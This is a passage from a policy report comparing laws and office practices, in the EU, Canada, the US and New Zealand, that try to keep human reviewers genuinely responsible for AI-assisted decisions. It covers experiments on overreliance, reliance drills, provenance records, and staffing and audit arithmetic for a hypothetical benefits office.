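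The explanation is less likely to reveal an unread AI output from an earlier stage. Suppose an AI tool summarised a home visit last year, and an official now uses a different tool to assess the claim. Because nothing in the file shows that AI wrote the summary, the official treats it as a colleague's account and would explain only the new tool. The Act has no general requirement to mark which parts of a case file came from AI.

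### Postponed until December 2027

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new date. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the matching parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

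The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use on the new start date only if their design later changes significantly. An employer that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design of their systems has not changed significantly.

In the meantime, deployers still have some duties under the Act:

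- They must not use AI for prohibited purposes, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits.
- They must take measures to support *AI literacy*, meaning the knowledge and skills that staff need to use AI sensibly.
- They must disclose certain uses, including deepfakes and the use of emotion recognition.

The AI literacy duty has become weaker. Employers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to support its development, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and put a particular burden on smaller firms. An office could comply by running a sensible course and still give its staff too little time to apply what they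 learned.

The disclosure duties rarely help someone who receives an official decision. Kowalski explains that deployers must label AI-generated text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it or exercised editorial control. A letter refusing one person's benefit does not inform the public, so it needs no label. Providers must also design chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI system, but this duty does not apply when an employee uses AI to help write a reply.

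It is unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies yet. The amending law delays only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the right appears to have started in August 2026. But the delayed parts include the rules that define a high-risk system, and the exemption for existing systems is not limited to Chapter III. A deployer could use either point to argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 yet. The Commission's timeline does not list the right among the rules enforced since August 2026. Someone refused a loan now would do better to rely on the GDPR, which still applies in full. Discrimination law and national administrative law also still apply in full.

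### Canada scales human involvement to impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before launching a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire used to assign the system one of four impact levels. These range from level I, for decisions that have little or no impact and are easy to reverse, to level IV, for decisions that can have very serious and irreversible effects.

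At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, humans must intervene at specified points and make the final decision. Departments must also give people notice and a meaningful explanation of how and why they reached the decision.

If software renews a simple permit, the department can say so, take responsibility for the system and spend its officials' time on harder cases. This is more candid than asking an official to sign everything, which can suggest that a person considered an application when nobody did.

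For the highest-stakes decisions, the directive guards against relying on the system alone by requiring a human to make the final decision, but the review can still be token if the department gives that person 300 cases a day. The directive also does not specify whether that person must be the official named in the relevant statute. Departments complete the questionnaire themselves, so they have some incentive to describe a system's effects as mild.

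The directive partly covers unread outputs. It applies to a tool that summarises interviews for an official, because the tool assists a decision, so the department has to assess the tool before using it. But the assessment is of the tool in general, and would not show a later official which sentences in a file came from the tool.

### US agencies and the "principal basis" test

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum sets special rules for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. As in the EU, human oversight does not by itself take a system out of the category.

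Agencies had a year to apply minimum practices to these systems or stop using them. They must test a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should be able to get human review and to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies can waive some of the requirements, and the rules do not cover national security systems.

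The test fits well when an official adopts an AI system's output without weighing anything else, because the output is then plainly a principal basis for the decision. It fits less well when the official reads only an AI-written summary of the file, because the agency might say that the official relied on the whole file.

The memorandum would not have given DOGE the legal power to cancel grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities, although testing might have exposed a prompt that asked about DEI without defining it, and an impact assessment might have alerted the acting chair to ChatGPT's role. The memorandum is also an instruction from one part of government to another, so a person who loses a benefit generally cannot sue an agency just for ignoring it.

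### Decisions that only a clinician may make

Some laws specify which profession must decide. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI or other software to review treatment requests. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software must not base its determination solely on data about a group of patients.

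SB 1120 addresses sole reliance on AI more directly than a general oversight requirement does, because it specifies what the reviewer must consider. A doctor who denied one claim a second could not have considered any patient's history. The law also requires the decision-maker to hold the right qualification, which addresses part of the authority problem.

Medicare Advantage has similar federal rules. Plans must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient, and a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review a denial on those grounds. The agency that runs Medicare said in February 2024 guidance that plans may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but cannot end care based on the prediction alone. They must first reassess the patient's condition.

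That guidance closely fits the dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool, although it appeared after Gene Lokken's care had ended. Such a rule cannot easily protect a reviewer from pressure to meet a company target. Enforcement is also weak, because the judge in that case held that federal Medicare law overrode most of the patients' claims. Patients therefore depend heavily on appeals and the regulator.

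Neither set of rules ensures that the medical record is reliable. A physician who carefully reads a note in which an AI scribe invented an examination has met every legal requirement, even though part of the decision rests on text that nobody verified. Separate rules on AI drafts, such as California's law on police reports, address that problem.

### Colorado and New Zealand

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, but legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. The 2026 law that Nguyen and colleagues describe divides liability for discrimination between developers and deployers.

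That rule gives both companies a reason to test for bias. It does much less to close accountability gaps, because a tool that treats every group equally creates no liability for discrimination, even if nobody reads its outputs. Dividing liability between the two companies also doesn't identify the employee who should have made the decision.

The New Zealand Law Commission's 2026 review is broader because it covers technology that only assists an official. It could therefore examine all three failures, including an unread summary that shapes a decision that a human formally makes. However, the review does not itself impose duties on agencies.

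### Green's objection to oversight mandates

Many of these laws depend on people being able to correct an AI system when required to. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies and found that people are generally unable to perform the required oversight. He also found that requiring it anyway makes flawed tools look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto the staff who use them.

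Green would require agencies to justify a tool before they adopt it. An agency would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and produce evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could use the tool only if it was approved through a democratic process. For example, a benefits office that planned to have an official check each refusal would have to show, before launch, that officials with that tool and that workload catch its mistakes.

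The evidence about reviewers supports Green's doubts about oversight, but it does not show that oversight always fails, since Allegheny County's call workers overrode many incorrect scores. A law that requires only "a human in the loop" does not distinguish these workers from reviewers who copy a tool's bias, and Green's criticism applies most strongly to this kind of policy.

Defenders of mandates can reply that a law can be more specific, setting out the reviewer's authority, the time available and the testing required. Article 26 of the AI Act already requires reviewers to have authority, SB 1120 lists what a clinician must consider, and M-25-21 requires testing before deployment. These provisions answer much of the objection about ability, but none sets a minimum time per case. Without one, an employer can appoint a qualified reviewer with full authority and then assign more files than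 anyone could read.

Specific mandates also do not remove the concern about legitimacy. A well-trained reviewer may make people more willing to accept a tool that an agency should never have used, such as one that predicts dishonesty from someone's postcode. Green's proposal to require a justification beforehand could stop that tool altogether, whereas a reviewer can only reject its outputs one at a time. But agencies would write the justifications, and few members of the public have the time or expertise to test them.

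Even if an agency proves that its tool is accurate and that its officials catch most errors under test conditions, this does not show that an official decided a particular claim. If the law requires an official to decide each claim, the official must still read the file unless legislators change the law. They could let software decide such claims and make the agency answerable for the system as a whole, as Canada allows for decisions with less impact.

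## Which measures close which gap, and do they work?

A law can require competent reviewers with authority, but each organisation still has to arrange the work so that those reviewers actually make the decisions. The measures that help depend on the failure. Researchers have tested several ways to keep people from relying solely on the AI. The evidence for keeping better records, or for giving authority back to the person who signs off, comes more from disputes that went wrong and proposed frameworks than from experiments.

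### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Officials usually see the AI's recommendation first and then confirm or change it. An office can reverse this order by having the official read the file and enter a provisional decision, with a sentence of reasons, before the software shows its recommendation. A court can later use the dated first entry to see what the official thought without the tool.

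Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI's assessment. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements about three criminal cases and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low, with help from a supposed AI system. In one case, the AI's assessment contradicted the witness statements. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2 per cent were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw the assessment first.

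Much of this advantage disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the AI's answer and had to confirm or change their own. Only 43.2 per cent of them were then right, which was not significantly better than the 34.2 per cent among people who saw the AI's answer first. Few participants adopted the AI's wrong answer (25 of the 150), but 67 chose "medium". Seeing the AI's answer first helped when it was right. Among people who saw it first, 63.2 per cent judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35.1 per cent of those who judged alone.

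Deciding first may therefore improve the record more than the final decision. If an official first records accepting that a claimant was in hospital and then refuses the claim, an auditor can ask what changed the official's mind, but only if the office has kept both entries.

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed a case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when it gave its opinion second, which was not a significant difference. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75 per cent.

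Other ways of making people stop and think have had mixed results. An experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reduced people's reliance on wrong predictions, but also on right ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three such measures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review AI plans for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Participants thought "what if" questions were more helpful, so an office that chooses a measure just because its staff like it may not get the most effective one.

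The main drawback is the time it takes to read the file properly. A small design choice can also remove the benefit. In the breast-screening programme described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the list of waiting scans already showed which ones the AI had classified as normal. Some radiologists read all of these together in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest. A benefits office would make the same mistake if its work queue marked claims "likely refusal".

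### Reasons for agreeing

An office can make agreeing with the tool as much work as disagreeing by requiring a short reason for every decision.

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested whether having to give reasons makes people less likely to accept flawed AI suggestions. Each of 129 university students wrote a proposal and received eight AI suggestions, four of which contained deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. Half the students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, and the others also had to write down why. Writing reasons cut the acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65 to 41 per cent. Acceptance of sound suggestions did not fall (81 per cent without reasons, 86 per cent with them).

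Requiring a separate click for each suggestion did not have the same effect. In a further group that could accept all eight suggestions at once, 32 per cent of students did so. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately but without giving reasons, 31 per cent still accepted all eight. An office that replaces its "approve all" button with 50 separate buttons may therefore gain very little.

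These results may not fully apply in an office. The exercise was ungraded, and half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a working tool would produce. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that something was wrong, or slowed them down. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs, so officials may have less room to improve than students did.

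An auditor can test written reasons if they mention details of the case. The auditor can check "Savings of £17,400 on the March statement" against the file, but "agree with recommendation" could appear on any claim. Some of Tao's students wrote "Not really necessary" about every flawed suggestion. Others rejected the invented theory only because it did not suit their argument, without noticing that it was invented. Officials under pressure could also ask a chatbot to write their reasons, so someone has to read a sample and question the officials about them.

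### Planted mistakes

An office can add known mistakes to the AI's output and count how many each reviewer catches. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure for this. The organisation chooses a mistake that a competent person would notice, assesses the risk, runs the drill, repairs any harm and debriefs the reviewer. Someone who misses the mistake gets a warning at first and training if the problem continues. In a benefits office, the software would have to hold back every altered letter so that none reached a claimant.

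Hunter and colleagues did not test their proposal, but airports have long used something similar. Software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and tells screeners immediately when they spot one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require these systems, and warn that unrealistic images could make them less effective.

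Some experimental evidence suggests that planted targets help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens full of letters for rare target letters. In an experiment with 32 students, adding extra targets raised the share of real ones they found from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent. But in another experiment, planting one letter did not help students find a different letter they were also looking for. If the same is true of paperwork, planting wrong names would make officials better at spotting wrong names, but no better at noticing that a summary leaves out a stay in hospital.

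The drills show how often each reviewer catches each type of mistake, which is direct evidence of attention. They also take staff time and can damage morale. Hunter and colleagues worry that employees will become anxious about being tricked, reject good advice or turn to AI tools that nobody monitors. Staff may also learn what the planted mistakes look like and check only for those. Bara, who recommends similar tests for experienced teams, expects them to be among the first things an organisation drops under pressure.

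### Keeping unchecked text out of the file

A provenance record for an AI summary should identify the model, its instructions, the source material, and the person who checked the text and what they compared it with. Software can fill in most of this automatically. The record has to stay with the text when someone copies it into another document, or the next reader will not see it.

Such a record is harder to keep when a person and an AI tool write something together over a long conversation. Bara suggests noting each point where the AI proposed a change of direction and the person agreed. Bara also suggests that every 25 to 30 minutes, the person write down what they have decided and why, without the AI's help.

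Provenance records can turn into form-filling when the software ticks the "checked by" box by default. An auditor can test the entry by asking the named person which document they used. The humanities grants case is a good argument for keeping these records, but it does not show how often people read them.

If an office kept both the tool's drafts and its inputs, a court could see which claims an official added, removed or left alone, as with police reports. Storage is cheap, but a few cosmetic edits could make an unread draft look checked.

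An *authorised-release* rule goes further by keeping AI text out of the official file until a named person accepts it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) sets out such a framework for safety-critical work. For each task, the organisation records the requirement, who or what may accept the result, the evidence they need, and what happens if that evidence is missing, which can be rejection, a fallback or a decision by an authorised person, but never acceptance by default.

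Tan applied the framework to the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 tasks. An AI-generated design program had to pass 23 automatic checks, and a person had to accept AI-written drafts. Some stress results looked favourable but lacked the evidence that the plan required, so they went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing. This was a single demonstration by the framework's author, who does not claim that it made the work safer or faster.

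In a benefits office, the official who made a home visit would have to accept the AI summary of it before any colleague could open the summary. If they no longer remembered the visit well enough to check the summary, the file would contain their original notes instead. This would stop colleagues from treating a summary as established fact when no one had taken responsibility for it.

Acceptance gives a text authority, as Tan points out, but does not make it correct. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a lawyer filed invented rulings without catching them, and the trial court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later set aside. People can also start clicking through the acceptance step without checking the text. The rule works best when the person accepting the text has first-hand knowledge and must answer questions about the text later.

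### Returning power to the person who signs

To fix a mismatch of authority, an organisation first has to find out who decides what. Zheng and colleagues suggest a map that lists each activity, who performs it, and who may make the important decisions about it. A benefits office could keep a register like this:

| Step | Who does the work | Who may decide or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a decision | AI tool | Claims official |
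| Decide whether a claimant had good cause | Claims official | Claims official, or an appeals officer |
| Set the score that triggers a fraud check | Data analyst | Head of fraud policy |
| Change the tool's instructions | Vendor's engineer | Head of claims decisions |

The register becomes useful evidence when an auditor compares it with the software's logs. The comparison might show that the analyst changed the fraud score and the head of policy has no record of it. Writing the register might take a few weeks, but someone then has to update it whenever staff or software change. The register also cannot create legal power, so an entry naming DOGE as the decision-maker would not have made its cancellations of the humanities grants lawful.

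**Freedom to disagree.** Reviewers need protection from being punished, through targets, for overriding the tool. The office can ban quotas for agreeing with the tool, give reviewers someone to consult about difficult cases, and keep the number of overrides out of performance reviews. Managers should still examine the reasons for overrides, because a reviewer may reject good advice out of prejudice. A court could tell whether the protection was real from performance reviews, targets and disciplinary records.

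Bara builds a similar protection into the rules for delegating work to AI. A team gives the AI more independence only after three to eight work cycles with few errors, depending on the level of independence. If quality falls, any team member can reduce the AI's independence immediately, without formal approval. These rules make it easier to take work back from the AI than to give it more, which reverses the usual pattern.

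**An owner for the settings.** Reviewers can correct only the cases they see, so whoever decides which cases reach them partly controls what they can correct. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) recommends that public bodies and their suppliers record who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. The office can name an owner for each threshold and prompt who must approve any change to it. Before approving a change, the owner should see it tested on last month's claims.

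The test takes time and may delay urgent repairs. It can also become a formality if the owner approves every vendor update without looking at the results. Bara insists on naming a person because nobody has enough incentive to maintain checks when only "a process" is accountable. But a named owner may never see an individual claim, so naming one does not replace a decision that the law requires an official to make.

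Zheng and colleagues offer their map as a basis for future comparisons, and Bara leaves field tests to later research. Neither has shown that a register changes who decides in practice.

### Redesigning a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office has ten reviewers, each with 420 minutes a day for casework, and an AI tool that recommends a decision on every claim. A proper review takes 12 minutes, so each reviewer has time for 35 a day (420 ÷ 12). The office sets a daily quota of 120 claims per reviewer, which leaves 3.5 minutes for each claim.

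Forms and training courses cannot make a 12-minute review fit into 3.5 minutes, and some measures would make things worse. If written reasons add two minutes to a proper review, the daily limit falls from 35 claims to 30. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found in a pathology experiment that time pressure also increases the influence of the AI's answer. Asking officials to decide before they see the AI's advice may not help. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites research suggesting that, when time is short, people may balance speed and accuracy better if they see the advice first.

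The office has to change the number of reviewers, the number of claims they review or who makes the decisions:

| Option | Reviewers | What happens to 1,200 claims a day |
|---|---|---|
| Present quota | 10 | Officials sign all 1,200, after 3.5 minutes each |
| More staff | 35 | Officials properly review all 1,200 |
| Fewer AI-assisted claims | 10 | Officials properly review 350, and 850 wait |
| Open automation | 10 | Software decides all 1,200, and officials hear appeals |

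Hiring 25 more reviewers is the only option that gives every claimant a prompt decision by an official who has studied the file. It is also by far the most expensive, and may cancel out the savings that led the office to buy the tool.

If the office instead limits each reviewer to 35 claims, 17,000 will be waiting after 20 working days. A claimant with no income might reasonably prefer a hasty decision now to a careful one next year. The limit is realistic only if the office can reduce the number of claims, for example by no longer reassessing people whose circumstances have not changed.

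With open automation, each letter says that software made the decision, names the senior official responsible for the system and explains how to reach a person. Reviewers no longer sign decisions they have not considered, and can spend the whole day on appeals. At 12 minutes each, they could hear 350 a day, or 29 per cent of all decisions. But appeals usually raise harder questions, and at 36 minutes each, reviewers could hear only 116 a day, or just under 10 per cent.

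A mixture would probably work better. Suppose 900 of the daily claims depend on fixed rules, such as a savings limit, and 300 need judgement about matters such as good cause. Reviewing the 300 properly takes 3,600 of the 4,200 available minutes. The remaining 600 minutes allow only 16 appeals of 36 minutes each, but three extra reviewers would raise that to 51. The office would have 13 reviewers instead of 35, and an official would still decide every claim that needs judgement.

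The division has to be honest, so any claimant who raises something the rules do not cover should go to a reviewer automatically.

An AI reviewer could help find mistakes in automated decisions. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested one on AI-written financial drafts, some of which contained one wrong figure. The reviewer caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of the accounts, and all of them with nine lookups.

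### What 29 files can show

After the redesign, the office still needs to know whether officials read the files they approve. Suppose they leave 10 per cent of approved files unread, and an auditor can always tell whether a file was read. If the auditor checks a random sample of 29 approved files, the chance that all of them were read is 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. The auditor therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unread file.

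If ten per cent of files go unread, every reviewer could be skipping an occasional file, or one of the ten could be reading nothing. The sample would probably detect either problem, but one unread file would not show which it was, so the auditor would then have to check more files from each reviewer.

Larger samples are necessary for rarer failures or weaker tests:

| Approvals left unread | Share of unread files the auditor recognises | Files needed for a 95% chance |
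|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 29 |
| 10% | Half | 59 |
| 1% | All | 299 |

Finding no unread files in a sample does not prove that there are none. Tan gives a standard rule that if a random sample of *n* independent cases contains no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/*n*. For 29 files that limit is roughly 10 per cent, so finding none would be weak reassurance for an office that makes thousands of decisions a week.

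The hardest part for an auditor is telling whether the official read the file. A log showing that the official never opened the claimant's letter is strong evidence that they didn't. If the official opened it for only four seconds, the auditor can give them the original documents without the AI's recommendation and ask them to explain the decision. The auditor should do this within a few days, because even a careful official will forget a routine claim. An official who first studies the file during the interview may also give a convincing explanation, so the auditor should compare it with the reasons recorded at the time of the decision.

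At 30 minutes a file, the audit takes about two working days. That is much less work than Bara suggests for teams with no track record, which would start by checking 20 per cent of the output from tools that work without individual review. For this office, that would mean 240 claims a day, enough to occupy almost seven full-time reviewers. The smaller audit is better for finding out whether officials read their files, while the larger one would also correct many individual mistakes.

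The audit can become a formality if managers choose the files, warn the reviewers or accept "I would have read it" as an answer, and then the arithmetic no longer applies. An auditor from outside the team should draw the sample and report the results to someone who can change the quota.

### Open automation or a nominal reviewer?

A benefits office that cannot afford 35 reviewers may be tempted to keep the ten it has and still describe the decisions as human. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this use of "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it reassures people without telling them what the human does. If the office openly automates the decisions instead, it at least tells claimants the truth, and responsibility falls on the people who chose and configured the system rather than on a reviewer who had 3.5 minutes per case.

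A hurried human reviewer may also add mistakes as well as delay. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Where the AI was better than the people, adding people reduced performance. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5 per cent of the time with AI help and 37.2 per cent without it. The AI alone scored 77.1 per cent.

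The strongest objection is that many people never appeal. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 60 claims a day, and a reviewer with 3.5 minutes per claim catches and corrects a quarter of them, or 15. Appeals would correct as many only if at least a quarter of the wrongly refused claimants appealed and won. If they appealed as rarely as patients in private US Medicare plans (about 12 per cent) and always won, appeals would correct only about seven. Claimants who are ill, cannot read the letter well or have lost their home are probably among the least likely to appeal, though people with strong cases may appeal more often.

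Even a successful appeal may come too late for someone who has already missed a rent payment. Nominal review, by contrast, can stop a bad decision before it takes effect, and it catches some obvious mistakes without requiring anything from the claimant.

A strong appeal system can reduce these problems. Claimants should be able to start an appeal by phone, and existing payments should continue until the appeal ends. The appeals officer should read the file before seeing the software's recommendation, and have the power to replace the decision. When an appeal reveals a fault in the system, the office should find and correct every similar case, including those of people who never complained. Without these features, an appeal can become another token review in which an official confirms the same output.

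For claims that depend on fixed rules, open automation with such an appeal is better than nominal review, if the law permits it and the office also audits refusals that nobody appealed. For the 300 claims a day that need judgement, neither arrangement gives claimants a first decision by an official who has considered their case. If the law requires such a decision, the office has to find 60 hours of reviewers' time a day or persuade legislators to change the law.
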